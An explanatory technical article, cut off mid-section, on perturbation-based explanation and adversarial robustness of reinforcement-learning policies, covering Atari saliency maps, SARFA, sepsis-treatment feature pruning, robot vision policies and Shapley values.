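# Perturbation analysis of reinforcement-learning policies for explanation and for robustness training

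## Reinforcement-learning policies and what it means to perturb their input

Perturbation analysis studies a trained reinforcement-learning policy, the function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. An analyst changes part of an observation, keeps the policy's weights fixed, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers use this measurement to explain policies, by scoring how much each part of an observation influences the action, and to train policies whose behaviour stays reliable when a sensor errs or an attacker tampers with the input. Most of these policies are neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for an action directly off a large network's weights, so researchers test how they respond to different inputs.

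### Agent, observation, policy and value in a game of Pong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. In the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, a software version of the Atari game, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. The agent gains points when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses them when the ball passes its own. It has six actions, but Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, checked them by hand and found only three distinct effects (up, down and nothing). By default each observation is a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels.

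A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, while an observation may leave things out. A single Pong frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so it is an observation. Designers supply the missing information in different ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) fed its networks the last four frames at once, while *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used a network with a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. Papers often write $s$, the symbol for a state, when the policy receives an observation, as OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Part 1* points out. Below, $s$ is the observation unless the text calls it a state.

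The policy, written $\pi$, may be deterministic (one action per observation) or stochastic, in which case $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ given $s$. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the figure Greydanus and colleagues used, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent follows $\pi$ from state $s$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Suppose the ball is heading for the top corner and the paddle sits just below it. Moving up might have a Q-value of 0.9 and moving down one of −0.8. If the policy moves up nine times in ten and down otherwise,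 the state's value is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.73. In practice, a network can only estimate these quantities.

A network for a game like Pong ends in one number per action. In a stochastic policy those numbers are logits, raw scores that can take any value, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_a$ and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

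Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for up, stay and down become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A deep Q-network (DQN) has the same structure, but its final numbers are estimated Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the largest one. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's joints, the network typically outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the agent samples its action from that distribution.

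### Measuring a change

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the observation, from $s$ to $s'$, with the weights held fixed. (Textbooks often use $s'$ for the next state; here it always means the changed observation.) Every measurement in this field has the form

$$D\big(f(s),\, f(s')\big),$$

where $f$ is some output of the network and $D$ is a distance. The analyst has to decide what to change, which output to read, and how to measure the difference. The last of these looks like a technicality and isn't one.

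The simplest distance is the squared difference, $\tfrac12\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$ for logits, or $\tfrac12 (V(s)-V(s'))^2$ for a single value estimate. The other common distances compare the action probabilities before the change, $p$, with those after it, $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_a p_a \log (p_a/q_a)$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows very large when $q$ gives almost no probability to an action that $p$ favours. Total variation is $\tfrac12\sum_a |p_a - q_a|$, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same set of actions. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is the easiest to interpret.

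These distances can disagree badly. The table works through three invented perturbations of a three-action policy, using natural logarithms.

| Logits before | Logits after | Half squared difference | KL divergence | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 1, 0 | 9, 1, 0 | 4.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

In the top row, the perturbation removes the policy's preference entirely, yet the squared difference is the smallest in its column. In the middle row, every logit rises by 3. Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so the agent behaves exactly as before, but the squared difference is the largest in the column. In the bottom row, the policy gives one action a probability near 1 both before and after the perturbation. A probability-based distance is therefore very small, although the network's margin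 has shrunk by three units. This insensitivity may partly explain why Greydanus and colleagues got sharper images from logits than from softmax outputs.

KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments: swap $p$ and $q$ in the top row and 0.27 becomes 0.31. People put up with this because KL is convenient. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, relied on a standard inequality,

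$$D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}},$$

which means that pushing the KL divergence down also caps the total variation. (In the top row the cap is about 0.36 and the true figure 0.33.) For bell-curve policies whose spread does not depend on the observation, KL reduces to half the squared difference between the two mean actions, scaled by the variance. For robots, then, the squared difference and KL are more or less the same thing.

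The distances above can also be misleading when a policy always takes the top-scoring action. If a DQN estimates 10.01 for up and 10.00 for down, a perturbation that lowers the estimate for up by 0.02 switches the action to down, though every distance stays tiny. A perturbation can produce a large distance without changing the action, as in the middle row.

### One formula, two uses

To explain a policy, an analyst divides the observation into features. A feature is any part scored as a unit: a pixel, an image region, an object such as the ball, a sensor reading. For each feature $i$ the analyst picks a change that means something, such as blurring the region or replacing the reading with its average, and reports

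$$I_i(s) = D\big(f(s),\, f(s'_i)\big),$$

where $s'_i$ is the observation with only feature $i$ changed. The number $I_i$ is an importance score, and an image of the scores of all regions is a saliency map.

Robustness training starts from the same distance and drops the choice of feature. It allows every observation in a small set $B(s)$ around $s$, typically all those in which no input moves by more than a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and asks for the worst:

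$$\max_{s' \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|s')\big).$$

This maximum is the policy's worst-case sensitivity at $s$. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the same maximisation as a general definition of an attack on a neural network. Zhang and colleagues instead used the maximum to make the policy more robust. They measured it at states sampled from the agent's own play and penalised it during training, which pushes the weights towards a policy whose output changes little under small disturbances.

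The changes themselves look very different. An explanation may delete the ball from the frame and touch nothing else, while an adversary with a small $\epsilon$ may alter every pixel by an amount too slight to notice. In both cases the change affects only what the policy receives, and the ball carries on along its true path. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading: the plan suits the reported position, and the car hits a wall near its real one. (A large neighbouring literature alters the environment itself, for instance the mass or friction of a robot's parts. That is a separate problem with separate methods.)

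### Where the two uses came from

Perturbation maps and gradient maps both grew out of work on image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position, producing what is now called an occlusion map. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball in the picture remained visible, the top label became "tennis ball". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) instead built maps from the gradient, the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. A gradient map takes a single backward pass through the network, but it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes, in directions that may not correspond to any realistic image. Perturbation maps require a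 new run of the network for each change, but they let the analyst choose changes that are large and natural enough to be meaningful.

The first attacks on deep policies also used the gradient. Huang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method, which changes each input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Here the loss measures departure from the policy's preferred action. They attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. The smallest step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so converting the attacked frame back to that format erases the attack. An attacker would therefore need access to the scaled values, and I read this result as evidence of the network's sensitivity more than of a practical threat.

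Kos and Song ran a similar attack on a Pong policy and compared it with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect and noise of 0.05 seriously harmed performance, while the gradient attack succeeded at far lower levels. A gap like this is expected in a linear model. Their frames had 42 × 42 = 1,764 pixels. If each pixel carries equal weight, 1,764 one-unit changes in the same direction add up to 1,764 units, whereas changes of random sign mostly cancel and typically leave about 42. Kos and Song also retrained their policy on perturbed frames and found it harder to attack afterwards, an early and preliminary form of robustness training. Huang and colleagues describe their study as the first of attacks on a trained agent at test time, but Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with an earlier demonstration on DQNs.

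### Why a policy is harder to explain than an image classifier

On a single frame, a policy with a handful of actions is a classifier. It has the same layers, logits and softmax, with actions in place of labels, so methods built for classifiers run on it unchanged. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) accordingly lists both perturbation maps and gradient maps as ways to find the features that matter to an agent. Treating the policy as a classifier becomes a problem once more than one frame is involved.

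An agent's action helps determine what it observes next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. A changed action may do no harm, or it may lose the point. In Kos and Song's timing experiment, perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, did little harm, while perturbing only when the network's value estimate exceeded a threshold, about 120 times, did much more. The experiment covered one game and one training algorithm, but it seems safe to conclude that the size of the change in output at a frame is a poor guide to the change in return.

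Because of the same feedback, an analyst has no fixed test set. Huang and colleagues point out that the training algorithm and even the random initial weights affect which states an agent encounters while it learns, so two policies for the same task may rely on different features. Any average of importance scores is taken over the states a policy visits, which differ from policy to policy.

The explanation also depends on which output is measured. The network of Greydanus and colleagues outputs one logit per action and an estimate of the state's value, and the saliency maps for the two generally highlight different regions. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the trained policy's action depended on the ball and paddle, while the value estimate depended on the corner where the agent was digging a tunnel. A DQN combines the two in each Q-value, which is the sum of the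 state's value and the action's advantage, meaning how much better that action is than the policy's average. If hiding a feature lowers all six Q-values in Pong by 2, the squared difference is large, but only the estimate of the state's value has changed and the chosen action is the same.

Perturbation scores are harder to interpret when a policy has memory. Greydanus and colleagues perturbed only the current frame, so a network with memory may still hold the ball's recent path when the ball disappears from view. A low score for the ball then means that the policy could do without seeing it in that frame, but the policy may still rely heavily on the ball over the whole game. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts explanations by whether they address a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy, and a score computed on one frame addresses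 a single action.

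## Perturbing one region or feature at a time

To score each feature's importance, the analyst runs the policy on an observation, stores the output, changes one feature, runs the policy again and measures the difference between the two outputs. The analyst then restores the feature and repeats the process for the next one. This method works on anything that takes an observation and returns an output, including a conventional chess engine. When the change removes a feature's information, as nearly all the changes below do, the result is a removal score.

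Before running the loop, the analyst has to choose which unit to perturb, what change to make, which output to measure, and how to combine scores from many time steps. Published methods differ mainly in these choices, which can lead to quite different scores for the same policy.

### The choices to make first

For images, the smallest unit is the pixel, but changing one pixel rarely affects a network's output, and testing every pixel takes thousands of runs per frame. Patches require fewer runs and are large enough to hide a ball, but they don't follow the borders of objects. People reason in terms of whole objects, but the analyst needs a detector to find them. Sensor readings are already separate units. If the policy receives several stacked frames, the analyst must also choose whether to change the feature in the latest frame or in all of them, because a network can often recover a ball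 hidden in one frame from the others.

The simplest change is to paint the region a constant colour. In most Atari games black is close to the background colour, so a black square mostly deletes what was there. Elsewhere it adds a dark shape with sharp edges that the policy may react to. A blur adds no edges, but it doesn't change an area of uniform colour, so that area scores zero however much the policy depends on it. For a sensor reading, the analyst can substitute zero, an average, or a value from another observation. Any of these replacements can create an input unlike anything in training, a problem covered in the next section.

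The output compared can be the full set of logits or Q-values, the value estimate, or the chosen action's score alone. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) lists the common measures as $|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|$ for a DQN, and KL divergence or half the squared difference for a policy that outputs probabilities. Measuring all actions captures every influence of a feature, including its influence on actions the agent would not have taken. Measuring only the chosen action is closer to what people mean when they ask why the agent did something.

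Covering a longer stretch of play requires combining the maps of single frames, and even showing them as a video requires choosing how to scale their brightness. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compared scaling each frame to its own maximum with scaling the whole video to one maximum. It used gradient maps, but the choice is the same for removal scores. Frame-by-frame scaling made the video flash, and it also hides the difference between a frame where everything scores low and one where something scores high. With one scale for the whole video, transitions were smoother and frames with weak scores looked weak.

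In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use numbers instead of pictures. They add up the scores of all pixels in an object and average the sums over a fixed set of 50 observations. Their main method passes relevance backwards through the layers, and they repeat their key results with gradient and perturbation maps. Because the observations stay the same throughout training, any change in an object's total must come from the weights. However, a half-trained agent is scored on frames it might never reach, although they found similar results when they regenerated the frames at each evaluation. Adding up scores also favours big objects, such as a wall of bricks, which has far more pixels than a ball, so comparing the same object between two agents is safer than comparing two objects in one agent.

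### Blurring patches of an Atari frame

The best-known version of the loop comes from Greydanus and colleagues. They trained agents with an algorithm called A3C, on grey-scale frames of 80 × 80 pixels. For a position $(i,j)$, the method blurs a copy of the frame and mixes the copy into the original around that position:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I) \odot M(i,j).$$

Here $I$ is the frame, $A(I)$ is the whole frame blurred with a Gaussian of standard deviation 3 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a bell curve of weights between 0 and 1, centred on $(i,j)$, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the weight peaks at 1, it falls to about 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away, so the change fades out without a visible border. Greydanus and colleagues describe this as adding spatial uncertainty. Blurring spreads out the ball's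 pixels, so the policy gets less precise information about where the ball is.

The method then computes half the squared difference in the logits for a policy score, and in the value estimate for a value score. One run of the network gives both outputs, so the second map needs no extra runs. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 runs per frame. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 positions, and interpolated the result back to full size. With the unperturbed run, that makes 257 runs per frame, or about 514,000 for one of their 2,000-frame episodes. The coarse grid loses little because neighbouring masks overlap heavily, but this overlap also prevents the map from separating two objects a few pixels apart. The smooth blobs on the finished image get their shape from the mask and the interpolation, regardless of the policy.

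The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from the maps that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. As the ball approached, the scores were high around the agent's own paddle and low almost everywhere else, even at the ball. After the winning shot, they were high only around the ball. From watching the agent play, the researchers had first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

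That may be right, but the low score for the ball is weak evidence for it, since the network's memory could still hold information about the ball from earlier frames. The high score after the shot is odd for a different reason. No action can affect the outcome by then, so the ball is still relevant to the value estimate but not to the choice of action.

Greydanus and colleagues asked whether the Space Invaders agent sprayed shots at dense clusters of aliens or aimed at individual ones. The policy score rose on a particular alien before the agent fired, and the value score then rose on the same alien shortly before the reward. They interpreted this as aiming. This is probably the most convincing of their three interpretations, because there is no obvious reason why a spraying agent would produce this specific sequence.

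Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce behind it. The value score at the far left of the wall went from almost nothing to high within 20 frames and stayed high for the next 70, although one would expect promising tunnel sites to score high from early in the game. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" from one frame to the next. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, later tested claims of this kind on Atari games and concluded that saliency maps are better suited to exploring than to explaining.

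The maps were perhaps most useful on agents that played badly. In Ms. Pacman, the maps for several half-trained agents had high scores along the corridors and low scores on the ghosts and on Pac-Man. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero rather than a penalty when a ghost caught it. The map's exact accuracy hardly matters here, since anyone can check the reward function directly.

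Greydanus and colleagues also perturbed the network's memory. A memory vector has no spatial layout to blur, so they shrank it by 1% and measured how much the action probabilities changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect peaked just before the ball reached the paddle. They noted that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Image scores are ambiguous in the same way, because a region's score can rise either when the region becomes more important or when the choice between actions is close.

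### Masking whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made the object the unit. Their program finds objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the frame and marks the places where the two agree. It then paints each object over with the background colour and computes

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a),$$

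where $a$ is the action the agent chose and $s_o$ is the frame without the object. The score keeps its sign, which a squared distance throws away. A positive $w$ means that the estimated return falls when the object disappears, as it might for a cherry. A ghost would normally get a negative $w$.

The number of runs grows with the number of objects, as *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which presents the same method, also notes. Iyer and colleagues count $2k$ runs for $k$ objects, but $k+1$ are enough because the unperturbed frame is the same each time. A screen with ten objects therefore needs 11 runs, compared with 257 for the blur grid. This reduction depends on having templates for everything that matters. An object with no template gets no score, and a reader of the finished map can't tell it from an unimportant one.

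Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could use the maps by showing 40 participants clips of an agent playing Ms. Pacman. When asked whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just seen, participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to predict the agent's next move, participants with maps were right 58.0% of the time and those with ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference well within the noise. In one trial, the agent had to choose between a cherry on the left and pellets below. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted left, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted down. But another trial went the opposite way, so the cherry trial is only an illustration. The comparison also put the maps at a disadvantage, since the participants who saw them did not see the screenshots and could not always tell what an object was.

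Like the squared distance, $w$ responds when every Q-value shifts by the same amount. If removing a ghost makes all moves equally safer, the ghost gets a large negative score even though it did not affect the choice between left and right.

### Scoring the chosen action: SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, short for "specific and relevant feature attribution", a method designed to address this weakness. Its opening example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has nothing to do with the tactic, but both earlier methods give it a high score because removing it makes every move worth much less.

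SARFA begins by turning the Q-values into relative preferences with a softmax. Writing $\hat a$ for the chosen action,

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

The drop $\Delta p$ measures specificity. If a perturbation lowers all Q-values equally, the softmax does not move and $\Delta p$ is zero. For relevance, the method sets the chosen action aside, takes a softmax over the remaining actions before and after the perturbation, and computes the KL divergence $D_{KL}$ of the later distribution from the earlier one. A large value means that the perturbation has reshuffled the alternatives. Puri and colleagues convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

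$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either term is low. In their tests on chess puzzles, it worked better than the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean or the minimum.

The table applies all three scoring rules to an invented policy that has Q-values of 3, 1 and 0 and chooses the first action. "Squared distance" is half the squared distance between the Q-values before and after the perturbation, analogous to the blur method's score on logits. "Drop in Q" is the object-masking score.

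| Region | Q-values after perturbation | Squared distance | Drop in Q | Probability of chosen action | $K$ | SARFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3, 1, 0 | | | 0.84 | | |
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| B | 1, −1, −2 | 6 | 2 | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Perturbing A halves the probability of the chosen action and leaves it tied with the second. Perturbing B lowers every Q-value by 2, which does not affect the choice. The squared distance still gives B three times the score of A, and the drop in Q is the same for both. Under SARFA, A has a $\Delta p$ of 0.84 − 0.42 = 0.42, which with $K = 1$ gives a score of 2 × 0.42 / 1.42 = 0.59. The score for B is zero.

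Region C is harder to judge. Perturbing it leaves the chosen action's Q-value at 3 but raises the third action's to 3 as well. The relevance term lowers C's score from about 0.55 to 0.45. Puri and colleagues want such features to score low because they concern other actions. But suppose C is a ghost blocking the right-hand corridor. The agent goes left because of the ghost, and most people would call the ghost a reason for going left, so the relevance term wrongly lowers its score. SARFA users should decide beforehand whether such obstacles count as reasons.

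If removing a feature makes the chosen action more likely, $\Delta p$ is negative and the harmonic mean stops making sense, so an implementation needs a rule for that case, such as setting the score to zero. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every Q-value in the example by 100 doesn't change a greedy agent's behavior, but it lowers region A's score from 0.59 to about 0.009, because a softmax over tiny differences is almost flat. Scores from games with different reward scales are therefore not comparable. Anyone copying the formula from a secondary source should check the definition of $K$. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) prints it as the KL divergence itself. That would reverse the meaning of the term, and region A, whose divergence is zero, would score zero.

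Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players of intermediate to strong club level (ratings of 1600 to 2000). The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, 72.4% with SARFA's maps, 40.8% with maps scored in the manner of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.6% with maps scored by the drop in Q. Players therefore did worse with either of the last two kinds of map than with none, although the paper's text contradicts its own table by describing the drop-in-Q maps as marginally better than no map. The result is good evidence that SARFA picks out pieces that matter for the tactic. It does not show that the engine relied on those pieces, because a map can help a player by pointing to the right part of the board, whatever the engine computed.

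Like every technique that works by removal, the method also cannot score the importance of something absent. In chess, an empty file or an unguarded square can be the whole reason for a move, but there is no piece on it to remove. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces as a remedy but leave it to future work.

### Sensor readings and clinical data

Many policies take a list of numbers as input instead of an image that can be blurred. Permutation importance is a long-standing method for such data. The analyst arranges the data in a table with one observation per row and one reading per column, shuffles a single column, reruns the policy on every row, and counts how often the action changes. Each replacement is a real value of that reading, taken from a different observation. Drawing many replacement values for one row gives a score for that observation alone.

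Feature pruning instead disconnects a reading from the network's first layer by setting its weights there to zero. Because the first layer computes weighted sums, this has exactly the same effect as setting the reading itself to zero, so pruning is a perturbation with a replacement value of zero. How drastic that is depends on the units. A blood pressure of zero in raw units would mean the patient was dead, but zero is an ordinary value if the designers have rescaled each reading around its average.

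In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied both methods to a simulated intensive-care task. The simulation, built from about 17,000 patient records, groups patients' conditions into 716 states, each with 47 readings. The 25 available treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Because the simulation specifies the probability of every transition between states, a program called a model checker can compute a policy's survival probability exactly. This probability ranges from 0.633 for the worst possible policy to 0.8751 for the best. The policy under study reached 0.8751. It was trained first to imitate an optimal policy and then by reinforcement learning, with a safeguard that replaced any suboptimal action.

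To score a reading, Gross prunes it, rebuilds the set of states that the altered policy visits, and recomputes the probability of survival. This is a stronger measurement than any of the image scores above because it counts a changed action only as far as it lowers the probability of survival, and it includes the effects of the later states that the change leads to. Gross can do this because the model is small and fully known, which is rarely true outside benchmarks.

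Pruning one reading, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, caused the largest fall in survival. Permutation importance gave a similar result, ranking this reading first in 93.4% of states. Gross also reports that a patient reaches such a state with probability 1.0, but this adds little because nearly all states are of this kind. Gross suspects that the policy has learned to continue or adjust the last dose without really responding to the patient's condition, and warns that it could fail when the last dose no longer matches that condition.

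The evidence that the network relies on the reading seems good, since two different replacement values point to it. The evidence that it neglects the patient is weaker. An optimal policy in this model only has to recognise which of 716 states it is in, so it can use any reading that separates those states well, including one that stands in for the patient's condition. Units may also matter. Fluid volumes can vary by thousands of millilitres while a severity score varies by a few points, so unless the readings share a common scale, shuffling or zeroing the fluid volume may disturb the network more. The finding is still useful before deployment, because no one would have thought to look for it from the survival figure alone.

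### Robot policies that work from camera images

Researchers now apply the same loop to vision-language-action policies, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers usually train these networks at least partly on demonstrations, without a reward, but the loop works on any policy that maps observations to actions, however it was trained. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, studied one such policy, π0.5, on simulated tasks like stacking cups. Their unit is the token, one cell of a 16 × 16 grid laid over each of three camera views, for a total of 768 tokens.

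The method blurs many tokens at once instead of perturbing them one at a time. It applies 100 random masks with a mask ratio of 0.3, so each blurs around 230 tokens, and records the squared change in the predicted action. A token's score is the average change over the masks that blurred it. This needs fewer runs because each run contributes to the scores of hundreds of tokens. But because other tokens are blurred at the same time, a token the policy ignores completely still gets a score close to the average effect of blurring the others, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

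Zhang, Xu and colleagues then reduce each map to one number. They take the top-scoring tokens, which make up the first 10% of the total score, and compute the fraction that lie on things irrelevant to the task, such as wall colour or reflections. Over 41 tasks and five random seeds, this fraction had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so policies that depended more on the background tended to fail more often. Of the five cut-offs they tried, 10% gave the strongest correlation, so the true relation is probably somewhat weaker. It may also not be causal, because an unfamiliar task could both lower the success rate and scatter the scores. The fraction looks promising as a warning sign if the irrelevant regions can be labelled, which happens automatically in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

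Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the squared change in action can be misleading when several different actions are good. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, a slight blur might switch its choice from left to right and produce a very large score.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) perturbs much larger units (target objects, gripper, robot body, background) and measures the effect on task performance instead of the predicted action. Its results are easier to interpret for the same reason as those of the sepsis study, though each score requires running whole episodes. It interprets each drop in performance in light of the region masked and the style of replacement, which is sensible because hiding the gripper and hiding the table are not comparable. *ActGaze* (2026), which traces this line of work back to the Atari maps, uses perturbation scores as a training signal.

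### What the scores cost to compute

For image policies, computing time depends almost entirely on the number of runs. Huber and colleagues timed several methods on DQN agents for Atari games, all on one graphics card. They included RISE, which averages over random masks much as the robot study does.

| Perturbation | Setting | Seconds per map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black square | 1 pixel wide | 10.9 |
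| Black square | 2 pixels wide | 2.8 |
| Blurred circle | radius 1 | 22.8 |
| Blurred circle | radius 2 | 5.8 |
| Blurred circle | radius 3 | 2.6 |
| Blurred circle | radius 10 | 0.3 |
| RISE | 3,000 masks | about 5 |

Doubling the size of the patch cuts the time to about a quarter, because the number of positions falls with the square of the spacing. By that rule, a radius of 5 would take about 0.9 seconds. At the finest setting, a blur takes twice as long as a black square for about the same number of network runs, so preparing the images takes roughly half of its time. SARFA needs no extra runs and takes about as long as the perturbation it uses. The slowest method was LIME, which removes random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results, taking up to 34 seconds.

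Each run takes longer on a larger network. For the robot policy, one map took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as an ordinary decision (0.079 seconds). A hundred masks take less time than a hundred decisions because the graphics card processes them in batches. A map is fast enough to compute for auditing recorded episodes, but far too slow for monitoring a moving arm in real time. Scoring the sepsis policy takes little computation by comparison, about 34,000 runs of a small network to cover 47 readings in 717 states.

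Gradient maps avoid the loop. Xing and colleagues found them faster to compute than blur maps, but noisy and hard to interpret. Rosynski and colleagues agree about plain gradients, but found that guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave stable maps in both of the games they tried. Guided backpropagation also exposed two wiring mistakes in the value branch of an agent whose score had looked normal. Xing and colleagues instead retrained a copy of the policy until its plain gradient map resembled the original's blur map, which moves the extra computation from deployment to training.

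## Removing features in every combination with Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time underestimates the importance of two features that carry the same information. Suppose a self-driving car reads the direction of its destination and the distance to it from a road sign, and its policy can pick the correct turn from either one. Hiding only one of them changes nothing, because the policy can still use the other, so both features score zero. But hiding both makes the car turn left or right at random, and the probability of the correct turn falls from 1 to 0.5.

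Redundancy of this kind is common. A stack of four game frames contains four copies of anything that stands still, and a robot's joint angles largely determine where its hand is. The opposite error occurs when a policy needs both features. Hiding either one lowers the probability from 1 to 0.5, so the two scores add up to 1, although hiding both lowers the probability by only 0.5.

### Averaging over every order

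Lloyd Shapley proposed a remedy in 1953, for the problem of dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are features. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(C)$ be the policy's output when only the features in the subset $C$ are known. Game theorists call $v$ the characteristic function. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

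The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. So the formula gives the average change in output when $i$ is revealed, with the features revealed one by one in a random order.

With two features there are only two orders. Adding the direction first raises the probability of the correct turn from 0.5 to 1, while adding it after the distance changes nothing. The direction therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0. The distance gets the same, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.5. A policy that needs both features also yields 0.25 for each, because each then contributes only when it is added second. The Shapley values add up to the correct total in both cases, but they don't show whether the policy needs both features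 or only one of them.

Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Linearity: if an agent flips a coin to decide which of two policies to follow, a feature's score is the average of its scores under the two.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
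- Nullity: a feature that makes no difference to any subset gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from the other three properties, although Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) say it does in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it gives credit to features that do nothing. The mistake doesn't affect their results, which assume all four properties, but it matters here because the dispute over replacement values below is about nullity.

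### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The formula does not specify how to choose $v$, and a trained policy has no defined output when some of its inputs are missing. Beechey and colleagues first distinguish three things an analyst might want to explain, each of which needs its own characteristic function. Behaviour is the probability of an action. An outcome is what the agent obtains by acting, here its expected return. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer.

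For behaviour, they average the policy's output over the visited states that match $s$ on the known features:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid u).$$

Here $s_C$ denotes the known values, and $p(u \mid s_C)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $u$, counting only time in states that agree with $s$ on $C$. They prove that, among all policies that use only the features in $C$, this average has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy. For a robot whose actions vary around a mean with a fixed spread, the mean action replaces $\pi(a \mid u)$.

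For predictions, the average is the same, with the value estimate $\hat V(u)$ in place of the action probability:

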